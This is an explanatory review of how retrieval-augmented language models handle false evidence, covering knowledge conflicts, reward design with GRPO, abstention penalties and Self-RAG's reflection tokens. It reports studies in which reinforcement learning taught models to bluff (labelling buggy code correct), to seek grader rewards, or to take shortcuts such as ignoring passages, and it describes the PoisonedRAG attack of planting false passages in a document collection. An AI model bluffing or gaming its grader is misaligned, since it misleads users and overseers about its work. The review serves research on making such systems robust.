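# Training language models to assess retrieved evidence before answering: reflection tokens, rationales and reinforcement learning

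## How models use retrieved text, and what judging its credibility means

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds documents and a program adds them to a language model's input along with the question. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Without retrieval, it can use only its memory, or parametric knowledge, which is the information stored during training in its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Developers add retrieval because this memory has gaps and goes out of date. The retrieved text in the model's input is called the context.

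A plain RAG system searches once before answering. A search agent is a model that writes its own queries, reads the results and may search again before it answers. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which the model reasons about what information is missing, writes a query, receives the results in its context and reasons again, until it has enough information to answer. Special tags in the output separate reasoning from queries, and the surrounding software uses them to detect when to call the search engine.

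Both designs work well as long as the documents are accurate. Real search results include mistaken, outdated and deliberately false pages, and models tend to repeat the claims on such pages. Researchers have tried to train models to assess the evidence before answering. Some teach the model to grade each passage with a special token, some train it on written explanations of which documents to trust, and some use reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. It is far from clear that any of these methods teaches a model to judge credibility, because a model can also score well through simpler habits, such as answering from memory and ignoring the documents.

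### Four judgments about one passage

Take the question "How many neurons are in the human brain?" The usual estimate is about 86 billion. Suppose that a search returns two passages, both invented for illustration:

- Passage A, from a university's neuroscience page: "An adult human brain contains about 86 billion neurons."
- Passage B, from an unsigned health blog: "The human brain contains about 97 billion neurons, according to the latest counts."

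*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) reports a test item for which a model answered 86 billion without any documents and 97 billion after reading false ones.

Passage B is relevant because it is about the quantity the question asks for. It also supports the answer "97 billion", since anyone who accepts the passage should give that answer. A reader can check both points from the question, the passage and the answer, without knowing anything about brains. An answer is grounded, or faithful to its context, if it follows from the retrieved text, whether or not that text is true. By this definition, "97 billion" is fully grounded.

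Passage B is nevertheless false, and a reader can't tell this from its wording alone. Detecting the error takes prior knowledge, a second passage, or information about who wrote Passage B. Information about the writer bears on source credibility, which *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) defines as an attitude towards the entity a message comes from. The paper distinguishes this from message credibility, which is how plausible the claim is in itself. Source credibility is only evidence about truth. If the blog had copied the right figure and the university page had a misprint, a reader who trusted the university would have judged the sources sensibly but got the answer wrong.

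Models can favor some sources over others even without special training. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 openly available models pairs of contradictory tables about fictional people, buildings and products, with each table attributed to a made-up source. Because the facts were fictional and the alternatives equally plausible, the models could not use memory or common sense to choose between them. Eleven of the 13 models favored government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. Since no fact in the test was true, the experiment could not measure how often the preference would lead to right answers.

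A credibility judgment is an estimate of how likely a passage is to be true, based on its source, its content and how well it fits other evidence. A model must be able to make this estimate even when it can't answer the question from memory, because people need retrieval most for those questions.

### How often models follow false context

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds of knowledge conflict: between context and memory, between retrieved passages, and within memory. Passage B alone creates a conflict between context and memory for any model that has learned the usual figure. Adding passage A creates a second conflict, between the two passages.

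Findings on the first kind have changed since 2021. That year, Longpre and colleagues swapped names inside passages and found that models mostly still gave the answers they had memorized. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that later work attributed this result to the crude substitutions, and that strong models readily follow false evidence when it is coherent and convincing.

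Yigit-Sert tested the effect on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. Two models from 2024 first answered without documents. GPT-4o got 74 questions right, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 49. Each model then answered again with three passages, in four different mixtures of true and false passages. The true passages came from Wikipedia. A language model wrote the false ones, with instructions to subtly contradict the correct answer in a confident, encyclopedic tone. The prompt told the models to choose the most reliable information if passages conflicted. Yigit-Sert then measured the override rate, which is the share of questions answered correctly from memory that the model got wrong once it had the passages.

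| Passages in the context | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three true | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two true, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One true, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

GPT-4o lost more than a third of its correct answers even when every passage came from Wikipedia (first row), so false passages cannot explain all of the 56.8% loss in the last row. Compared with the first row, they account for about 19 percentage points, or 14 questions. Yigit-Sert suggests that the automatically selected Wikipedia passages were sometimes noisy or incomplete.

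The kind of error also changed, which a simple subtraction does not show. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each wrong answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive), and GPT-4o's average was 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with three true ones. Because the scale stops at 2, the wrong answers with true passages must have averaged 0.4 or less. Many of them were probably non-committal replies to unhelpful passages, whereas the false passages produced confident errors.

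The study is small. Adjacent rows often differ by only a few questions, and Llama's slight improvement in the last row reflects a single question. One author labeled all the answers by hand, and the false passages were synthetic. The overall decline in accuracy across the four conditions was statistically significant for both models, but the exact percentages should not be applied to other systems.

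A larger study on newer models is consistent with this. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 TruthfulQA questions, each with the most common misconception as its only context. The model answered 15.0% correctly. This was a deliberate worst case, and the authors did not test the model on the same questions without context.

Chen and colleagues also explain why a good score is hard to interpret. Suppose a model is asked whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, and the context says that it does. A model that answers "no" may have detected the false claim, ignored the passage, or given the answer it remembered.

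They tried to separate these possibilities with a five-step prompt, which asks the model to state the answer the context implies, state its own answer, compare the two, isolate the claim behind any conflict, and resolve it. On 2,250 questions with altered passages, the prompt raised Gemini's accuracy from 63.0% to 78.1%. On the same questions with the original passages, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.2%, so average accuracy across the two conditions fell by 1.3 points. The fourth step also asks whether the disputed claim violates established history or science, and a model that can't search further can answer that only from memory. The prompt made the model more likely to reject passages, whether they were true or false. Any claim that a training method makes models robust to misinformation therefore needs results on original passages as well as altered ones.

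### How training changes the behavior

Training changes a model's weights, while prompting does not. The simplest form of training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that it uses the same next-token prediction that built the model, applied to chosen examples and scored only on the response. A training example for the brain question could contain the question, Passages A and B, and a target response that marks Passage B as unreliable and answers "86 billion". The update makes each token of that response more likely after the tokens before it. Self-RAG, an early system of this type, learned to write its grading tokens this way.

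In supervised fine-tuning, a person or another model must first make the judgment and write it down. For search agents, this means writing out whole sequences of reasoning and queries, which Jin and colleagues describe as costly and hard to scale.

Reinforcement learning does without the written example. The model produces its own responses, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. An outcome reward depends on the final answer alone. The standard version for factual questions is exact match, which Jin and colleagues write as

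$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model's answer equals the reference answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Search-R1 and several other search agents learned from a reward that compares the final answer with a reference answer. If the reference answer is "86 billion", a response ending in "86 billion" earns 1 and a response ending in "97 billion" earns 0. The reward does not take into account the retrieved passages or the reasoning.

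A process reward scores intermediate steps. Jin and colleagues tested one that gives partial credit for a search whose results contain the reference answer, even if the model then answers wrongly. A query would earn this credit for finding Passage A, but not for finding only Passage B. Other process rewards credit the model for using retrieved text in its reasoning, and these can give just as much credit for careful reasoning from Passage B. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the general trade-off between outcome and process rewards. Outcome rewards are reliable when the check on the answer is trustworthy, but they don't show which steps helped. Process rewards are more informative, but they often come from another trained model, which can be biased and which the model in training can learn to exploit.

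Many of the experiments on search agents turn rewards into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The model samples a group of responses to the same question, and each response receives an advantage, a number saying how much better it did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

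Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $G$ is the group size. The update makes a response's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Other terms in the objective limit how much the model changes.

Suppose the model answers the brain question eight times with both passages in its context. Seven responses end in "97 billion" and one in "86 billion", so the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s. The mean is 1/8, or 0.125. The population standard deviation is the square root of 0.125 × 0.875, about 0.331. The advantages are then

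$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{1 - 0.125}{0.331} \approx +2.65, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0 - 0.125}{0.331} \approx -0.38.$$

*Token Hidden Reward* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for rewards of 0 and 1. If a fraction $q$ of the group is right, each right response gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. With four right answers out of eight, the advantages are +1 and −1, so a single right answer out of eight gets more than two and a half times the advantage of a right answer in an evenly split group. If all eight responses are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact values depend on which standard deviation is used. With the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, the single right answer would get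 about +2.47 and each wrong one −0.35.

Under an outcome reward, every token in a response receives the same advantage. Each token in the successful response gets +2.65, whether the response contains "Passage B comes from an unsigned blog", contains "I recall that the figure is 86 billion", or never mentions the passages.

### Credibility judgment, memory check or disregard

When training raises a model's accuracy on questions with false passages, at least three abilities or habits could explain the gain. The model may have learned to judge credibility. It may have learned a memory check, which rejects a passage because it contradicts the model's memory. Or it may have learned to disregard the retrieved text and answer as though the search had returned nothing. Disregard is a shortcut, a habit that earns the reward without the ability the reward's designers wanted to teach. A memory check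 is harder to classify. People also sensibly doubt claims that conflict with what they know when they judge credibility, but a memory check on its own fails where the memory is wrong or empty.

All three give the right answer to the brain question when the model already knows the figure. They part ways in other cases:

| Case | Credibility judgment | Memory check | Disregard of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
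| Memory right, passage false | Rejects the passage | Rejects the passage | Answers correctly from memory |
| Memory wrong, passage true | Can accept the passage | Rejects the passage | Repeats the error in memory |
| Memory empty, one true passage | Can accept the passage | Accepts the passage | Guesses or declines |
| Memory empty, two passages in conflict | Prefers the more credible passage | Has no basis for choosing | Guesses or declines |

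Yigit-Sert's override rate covers only questions the model could already answer. The rate with three false passages therefore belongs in the first row, where any of the three explanations could explain a low rate. The fictional entities used by Schuster and colleagues belong in the last row.

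## What a reward for correct answers can and cannot teach, in theory

An outcome reward can teach a model to judge credibility only if doing so earns more reward on the training questions than simpler habits do. That depends largely on which questions the trainers include.

### Four policies on the same questions

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which a model chooses its output. Consider four policies for handling retrieved text:

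- **Trust the passage.** The model repeats the passage's answer, and picks at random if two passages disagree.
- **Answer from memory.** The model ignores the passages and scores nothing if its memory is empty.
- **Memory check.** The model sides with memory whenever a passage contradicts it, and picks at random if memory is empty and two passages disagree.
- **Credibility judgment.** The model weighs the evidence for each passage. Assume for now that it always picks out the true ones.

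Each right answer earns one point. The table starts with 80 questions that come with a single passage, then adds two harder groups.

| Questions | Number | Trust the passage | Answer from memory | Memory check | Credibility judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory right, passage true | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Memory right, passage false | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Memory empty, passage true | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
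| *Total so far* | *80* | *60* | *50* | *80* | *80* |
| Memory empty, one true and one false passage | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| *Total so far* | *100* | *70* | *50* | *90* | *100* |
| Memory outdated, passage true | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| *Total* | *110* | *80* | *50* | *90* | *110* |

The memory check and the credibility judgment both produce correct answers to all of the first 80 questions, so the reward does not favor either one, however long training lasts.

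When two policies tie, the starting point matters. In a simple model of training, each policy $i$ has a score, and the model uses it with a probability $\pi_i$ that rises with the score. A training step then changes the score in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $r_i$ is the policy's reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward. Take a question where memory is right and the passage is false, and suppose the model starts by trusting the passage 65% of the time, checking against memory 30% of the time and judging credibility 5% of the time. The average reward is 0.35. The memory check's score rises by 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.195, and that of credibility judgment by 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.0325. Both policies always answer correctly here, but the one that was already common gains six times as much. The alignment research group Geodesic describes such "rich-get-richer" dynamics in its own toy model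 of how a model's starting point affects reinforcement learning.

Adding 20 questions with conflicting passages breaks the tie, because the memory check can only pick at random there. The ten-point gap assumes perfect judgment, but a model that is still learning will make mistakes. Suppose it misjudges one passage in ten and picks the true passage in nine conflicts out of ten. It then loses two points on the false passages and three on the true ones that memory can't confirm, so it scores 75 on the first 80 questions and 93 on all 100, compared with 90 for the memory check. With 12 or fewer conflict questions instead of 20, the memory check would score higher.

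A hybrid policy would do better than both. If the model relied on memory wherever it had an answer and weighed sources only when passages conflicted, it would score 98 with the same error rate. The weakness of this policy shows in the last group in the table. Suppose the model remembers who held a sports record when its training data ended, and a recent article correctly names a new holder. Checking against memory would lead the model to reject the article, just as it would reject a false one. To tell the two cases apart, the model has to consider when the article appeared, who published it and whether the fact can change.

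If trainers create false passages only for facts the model knows, and include no facts for which its memory is outdated, then a passage is false whenever it contradicts the model's memory. Training on this set always rewards the model for trusting its memory over a passage that contradicts it.

### Credit assignment

Researchers often give a more general reason why outcome rewards might fail to teach judgment, which concerns credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a response deserve the reward. The argument has three premises:

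1. The reward depends only on the final answer.
2. A model can reach the same right answer by judging the passages, by checking them against memory or by ignoring them. It can also reach a wrong answer after many sound steps.
3. GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage.

A right answer therefore reinforces every step that preceded it, and a wrong answer discourages every step, including the good ones. In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) call these problems "positive conflation" and "negative ambiguity", and argue that they lead search agents to rely on memory as a shortcut.

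The earlier question about neurons in the brain illustrates the second problem. An agent might find both passages, note that the blog is unsigned, decide to trust the university and then write "68 billion" by mistake. The reward would be 0, and the update would make both the wrong number and the remark about the unsigned blog less likely.

The premises are true of any single response, but training averages over many. Suppose half the responses in a large group check who wrote each passage, and 60% of these are right, compared with 40% of the others. Half of all responses are then right, so a right answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. The responses that check the author have an average advantage of +0.2, because 60% of them get +1 and 40% get −1. This signal is noisy, especially for an agent that takes dozens of steps, but with enough samples training should make checking more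 common.

Where judging the evidence leads to more right answers, poor credit assignment slows learning but doesn't prevent it. The argument applies fully where a shortcut is right equally often, as on the first 80 questions in the table. The average rewards are then equal, so more samples don't help.

### When every sampled answer is wrong

Training also needs at least one correct answer in a group, because GRPO learns nothing when every answer repeats the false passage. If the model initially resists the passage with probability $p$, a group of eight contains no correct answer with probability $(1-p)^8$. This is 43% for $p$ = 0.10, 66% for $p$ = 0.05 and 92% for $p$ = 0.01, so the false passages that fool the model most often contribute least to its training.

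Attempts to make training more efficient can worsen this. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) compares four rules for choosing training questions by how often the model solves them. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, a reward of 0 or 1 has variance $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the model is right half the time and zero when it always fails. Three of the rules prefer questions the model gets right about half the time. Applied to misleading passages, these three would skip the ones that always fool the model.

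In some settings, most of the training set yields no signal at first. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that a model failed all eight attempts at 2,559 of 3,096 programming tasks, or 83%. The model may still learn to solve such tasks, because what it learns on one task can carry over to others. After 25 steps of ordinary training, however, it had solved only 33 tasks for the first time. The share of cases that a model fails on every attempt may be quite different for misleading passages.

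What the model learns also depends on how it reaches its first correct answer. If it already knows the fact, the easiest way is to ignore the passage, and the update then reinforces ignoring it. Some methods produce such answers deliberately. Knowledgeable-R1, for example, samples some responses without the retrieved text. This solves the exploration problem only for questions the model can answer from memory.

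If the model has not memorized the answer and the only retrieved passage is false, no policy can find the right answer except by luck. The best response is to decline to answer, but exact match gives no credit for that.

### Why the standard reward favors guessing

Exact match scores both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as 0, so an answer with any chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining. A model that recognizes Passage B as unreliable but has no other information still loses nothing by answering "97 billion".

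An abstention-aware reward changes this by charging a penalty $\lambda$ for wrong answers, while abstaining still earns 0. An answer that is right with probability $p$ then earns $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%.

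The penalty can also distinguish between policies that get the same exact match score. Suppose the model remembers no answer to any of 50 questions, and each question comes with a single passage. The passages are true for 30 questions and false for 20. Checking them against the model's memory reveals no conflicts.

| Policy | Exact match | Penalty of 2 for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every passage | 30 | −10 |
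| Always abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Judge credibility, and abstain if the passage is false | 30 | 30 |

Under exact match, a model that accepts every passage earns as much reward as one that judges passages perfectly. With the penalty, a model that accepts every passage earns less than one that always abstains, and only a model that judges the passages can earn a positive reward. Even single-passage questions can then teach a model to judge credibility, as long as the passages contain clues to which of them are false.

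Evidence suggests that training for correct answers makes models abstain less. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared models on factual questions. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, its counterpart with extensive reinforcement learning, left 81. On questions that both attempted, V3 was 27.5% accurate and R1 was 34.6% accurate, but R1's accuracy was only modest on the additional questions it attempted.

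Reinforcement learning is not the only possible cause, because supervised training alone can also remove most abstentions. In the same comparison, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model left 2,492 questions unanswered. A version with supervised training on R1's responses left 76, and a version trained with reinforcement learning left 63. However, the supervised training may have passed on a habit that R1 acquired through reinforcement learning.

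### When a reward teaches bluffing

A penalty for wrong answers has to be the right size. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when reinforcement learning pushes a model toward a safe but dishonest response. In their main example, a model has to label a Python function "correct" or "buggy". If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and a program can check this. No test can fully confirm the answer "correct", so the model receives a reward for that answer without a check.

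Let $b$ be the payment for "correct" and $r$ the payment for "buggy" with a working counterexample. On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns $b$. An honest attempt earns $r$ with probability $p$, the rate at which the model's counterexamples work. If $k$ of the $n$ responses in a group are bluffs, the expected advantages are

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr - b).$$

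These formulas subtract the group's average from each reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing by it would shift the threshold. Bluffing spreads if $b > pr$, and honesty spreads if $b < pr$. For example, with $b = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, a model whose counterexamples work 40% of the time learns to call buggy functions correct, even though it could often have exposed the bug.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold on models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Four of their seven conditions used logic puzzles, two used code and one used abstention on grade-school math. They count a run as collapsed if the model gives an honest verdict on at most 20% of the relevant items. No run that started above the threshold collapsed, but runs that started well below it usually did.

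Just below the threshold, a model could still recover if its honest attempts improved fast enough. At a ratio of 0.95 on the easier logic puzzles, all four runs first became less honest and then recovered, ending 68–85% honest. Their success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86 during training. In control runs, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. All of these runs collapsed, so the original four recovered because the check rewarded improvement.

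A model has little room for this kind of bluff when its answer must exactly match a correct reference answer. The danger is greater with process rewards. Rewarding a model for calling a source unreliable, without checking whether it was, would have the same structure as the reward for "correct".

In a side result, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a code model only on buggy functions. After ten steps it identified 92% of buggy functions, compared with 26% when the training set contained both buggy and correct functions. But by step 30 it called every correct function buggy, whereas before training it had judged 80% of them correctly. This was a single run and did not involve retrieved text, but training only on false passages could plausibly teach a model to reject every passage.

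The abstention experiment used the penalty $\lambda$ described above. The starting model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so the critical penalty was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. With a penalty of about 9, the model was answering at most 3% of problems by the end of both runs. With a penalty of about 3, slightly above the critical value, the model kept answering in the only run.

Other teams have reported similar results, according to the same paper's literature review. Song and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse unanswerable math problems. Adding such problems to the training set, and rewarding refusal only on them, restored the refusals. Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) found that one penalty made a model abstain too much for a while, and that a harsher one made it abstain on everything. KARL, a 2026 method, has a separate exploration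 stage because a fixed reward for abstaining made models too cautious early on, and they stayed that way.

Abstention-aware rewards can therefore work, but too harsh a penalty teaches the model to refuse before it has learned to tell good passages from bad. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with high rewards for honest attempts and reducing them once the model has improved. On the harder logic puzzles, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a reward ratio where models trained without the high-reward phase fell to 4–15%. They did not test the schedule on abstention.

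They also examined models that had collapsed on the easier logic puzzles. A simple classifier, fitted to the model's internal activations before the training, could still separate the two kinds of puzzle, so the models still represented a distinction that they had stopped reporting. By analogy, a search agent that repeats false passages may still represent some information about their credibility.

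### Would more varied training help?

Arguably, all these problems come from narrow training sets, because every shortcut in the table fails on some group of questions. If training covered all the groups, including conflicting passages, outdated memories and questions with no good evidence, credibility judgment would be the only one of the four policies that kept earning rewards.

Recent theory supports part of this reply. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls it Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments.

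Suppose a training run has 10,000 questions. If they are all of one kind, a trick specific to that kind and a general strategy can each be reinforced on all 10,000. If they are split evenly among ten kinds, each specific trick can be reinforced on only 1,000, while the general strategy can still be reinforced on all of them, as long as what the model learns on one kind carries over to the rest. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL* found that enough variety lets a general strategy dominate even if it is very rare at the start. Varied questions might help a model learn to judge credibility in the same way.

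But the general strategy in both works is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward and producing it. For a search agent, this could mean learning how the training set was made. If a language model wrote all the false passages and the true ones came from Wikipedia, an agent could score well on every group in the table by preferring text that reads like Wikipedia. Varying the topics would not remove this habit, and it would fail when a person wrote the false page or copied Wikipedia's style.

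Evidence that reinforcement learning makes models reward-seeking is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run. The researchers taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and that users or other authorities preferred another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 but did not find the effect. Neither experiment involved judging retrieved documents.

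Varied training data can therefore teach a model to judge evidence only if it varies in the right ways. Covering a thousand topics adds little if every disagreement is between a well-known fact the model remembers and a machine-written falsehood in the passage. The training set needs to vary in whether the model remembers the right answer, a wrong one or none, whether the passage is true, and how the false passages were produced, so that no single shortcut can replace judgment in every case.

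### Predictions

These arguments lead to predictions that experiments can check:

- **Gains depend on prior knowledge.** If training taught a memory check, accuracy on false passages should rise mainly for questions the model could already answer without documents. Credibility judgment should also help with conflicting passages about facts it doesn't know.
- **True updates suffer.** Models trained on falsehoods about familiar facts should become more likely to reject true passages that correct an outdated memory.
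- **Source information matters only to a judge.** If a passage's wording stays the same and only its author or date changes, a model that judges credibility should sometimes change its answer. A model that relies on a memory check should not.
- **New kinds of falsehood remove some gains.** A model that learned to recognize the style of its training passages should do worse when people, or a different language model, write the false ones.
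- **The most convincing falsehoods change least.** Accuracy should improve little on questions where every early sample followed the false passage, unless lessons from other questions carry over.
- **Abstention follows the reward.** When memory is empty and the only passage is false, models trained with exact match should keep guessing. A moderate penalty for wrong answers should make them abstain more on these questions than on similar ones with true passages, while an excessive penalty should make them abstain on both.

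## Supervised training with reflection tokens

Supervised training can show a model what an assessment of evidence looks like, whereas a reward for correct answers leaves the model to find its own way of assessing it. The best-known supervised method of this kind is *SELF-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, October 2023), in which the model writes special reflection tokens between its ordinary words. These tokens grade a retrieved passage or the model's own answer.

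### The four types of token

| Token type | What it grades | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Whether a search would help with the next sentence | Yes, no, continue with the current passage |
| Relevance | Whether the passage helps to answer the question | Relevant, irrelevant |
| Support | Whether the passage backs up what the model wrote | Fully, partially, not at all |
| Usefulness | Whether the answer is helpful and informative | 1 to 5 |

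The support token can expose the model's reading mistakes. In one example, Self-RAG wrote that the businessman Rory Tapner had run the bank Coutts since 2010, although according to the passage he stepped down in 2015. The model then marked its sentence as contradicting the passage.

### How the model learns the tokens

Asai and colleagues used one model's labels to train a second model, which then prepared the training text for a third:

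1. GPT-4 labeled between about 3,800 and 19,300 examples for each type of token. The authors checked 20 labels of each type and agreed with 80–95% of them.
2. A version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, called the critic, learned to reproduce these labels. It matched GPT-4 on about 94% of retrieve and support labels, 80% of relevance labels and 74% of usefulness labels.
3. The critic annotated about 146,000 existing pairs of instructions and answers. Where it predicted that a search would help, a retriever looked for passages, and the critic graded them. The program inserted a relevant passage that supported the answer at least partially, or a random passage if there was none.
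4. Another Llama 2 model, the generator, learned to write both the answers and the tokens. After training, it works without the critic.

For an input $x$, an answer $y$ and reflection tokens $r$, the generator's training objective is

$$\max_{\mathcal{M}} \; \mathbb{E}\,\log p_{\mathcal{M}}(y, r \mid x).$$

Self-RAG trains its generator with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The loss excludes the retrieved passages, so the generator does not learn to write them. The critic labels the training text once, in advance, and never scores the generator's own outputs. Asai and colleagues contrast their method with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, but some later summaries describe Self-RAG as reinforcement learning, perhaps because reward models inspired the tokens.

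The retriever searched with the question and the finished answer together, and the program then preferred passages that supported that answer. The generator's training data therefore probably contained few relevant but false passages that contradict a correct answer.

### How the tokens choose an answer

When a user asks a question, Self-RAG searches if the probability of "yes" for the retrieve token exceeds a threshold, which is 0.2 for most tasks. The model then reads each passage separately and writes a candidate for the next sentence. Each candidate receives the score

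$$f = p(y_t \mid x, d, y_{<t}) + 1.0\,s_{\text{rel}} + 1.0\,s_{\text{sup}} + 0.5\,s_{\text{use}}.$$

The first term is the probability of the sentence $y_t$, given the question, the passage $d$ and the text so far. The other terms come from the probabilities of the reflection tokens:

- $s_{\text{rel}}$ is the probability of "relevant".
- $s_{\text{sup}}$ is the probability of "fully supported" plus half that of "partially supported".
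- $s_{\text{use}}$ is an average in which the five usefulness grades count as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

The system keeps the two best partial answers after each sentence and returns the best complete answer. Users can change the three weights without retraining the model.

In the earlier question about neurons, Passage A from the university gives 86 billion and Passage B from the unsigned blog gives 97 billion. If the model reads Passage A, writes "86 billion", and then assigns a probability of 0.92 to "fully supported" and 0.04 to "partially supported", the support score is 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.94. The table compares this candidate with two others, using invented probabilities.

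| Candidate | Sentence probability | Relevance | Support | Usefulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "86 billion", after Passage A | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 3.09 |
| "97 billion", after Passage B | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 3.13 |
| "86 billion", after Passage B | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 1.51 |

The false answer has the highest score by a small margin, and slightly different probabilities would reverse the order of the first two candidates. The last row shows a more general problem. If the model generates the correct figure from its parameters despite Passage B, the answer loses almost the entire support score because it contradicts the passage.

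No token records whether a passage is true. Asai and colleagues instructed GPT-4, when labeling support, to "not use any external information/knowledge" to judge the truth of the answer. They also define usefulness independently of whether the answer is factual. A more accurate critic would therefore be better at recognizing relevance and support, but would still give Passage B top grades. The model's memory can influence the choice mainly through the first term, if the model assigns "97 billion" a low probability.

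These definitions suit Asai and colleagues' goal of letting readers check each claim against a cited passage. A support grade that drew on outside knowledge would be less useful for that.

### What improved

The clearest comparison is with a Llama 2 model that Asai and colleagues fine-tuned on the same questions and answers, but without the reflection tokens or retrieved passages. This model also received retrieved passages at test time. All scores are percentages.

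| Test | Fine-tuned Llama 2 7B | Self-RAG 7B | ChatGPT with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, questions about obscure entities | 48.7 | 54.9 | 50.8 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 57.3 | 66.4 | 65.7 |
| PubHealth, true or false health claims | 64.3 | 72.4 | 54.7 |
| ARC-Challenge, science exams | 65.8 | 67.3 | 75.3 |
| ASQA, correctness of long answers | 31.0 | 30.0 | 40.7 |
| ASQA, citation precision | 5.0 | 66.9 | 65.1 |

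The largest gain by far was in citation precision, which measures how well the cited passages support the answer. Correctness on the same long answers fell by a point. The method mainly taught the model to write what its passages support, which also made it more accurate on most of these tests.

Asai and colleagues also measured how often a model's correct answer did not appear in the retrieved passages, and so presumably came from memory. This was true of only 2% of Self-RAG's correct answers, compared with 15–20% for three other models. The training thus made the model less likely to ignore the retrieved passages, but also more dependent on their accuracy.

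The ablations removed one component at a time and used 50,000 training examples. Training without the critic's tokens or without retrieved passages lowered accuracy considerably. Using only the top search result hurt performance on PopQA and ASQA, and dropping the support score hurt it on ASQA. Giving that score more weight improved citation precision but made the answers less fluent.

Newer systems match these scores with smaller models. In *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025) used reinforcement learning to train TIRESRAG-R1, a search agent with 3 billion parameters. Its answers contained the reference answer for 66.9% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 66.4% for Self-RAG 7B and 69.3% for Self-RAG 13B. The systems use different base models and retrievers, so the comparison provides little evidence about the value of reflection tokens.

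### Tests with planted false passages

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes an attack that adds five false texts per target question to the document collection. In the version that requires no access to the retriever, each text consists of the question followed by a passage written by GPT-4 to support a chosen wrong answer. Starting with the question makes the text easy to retrieve.

Self-RAG gave the planted answer to 77% of the target questions from Natural Questions, 87% from HotpotQA and 73% from MS MARCO. A basic RAG system did so for 97%, 99% and 91%, respectively. The reflection tokens may explain part of the difference, but Self-RAG also uses its own fine-tuned model. Corrective RAG, which has a separate component for evaluating retrieved documents, gave the planted answer to 74–78% of the questions. *PoisonedRAG* attributes the attack's success to the false texts being relevant to the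 questions.

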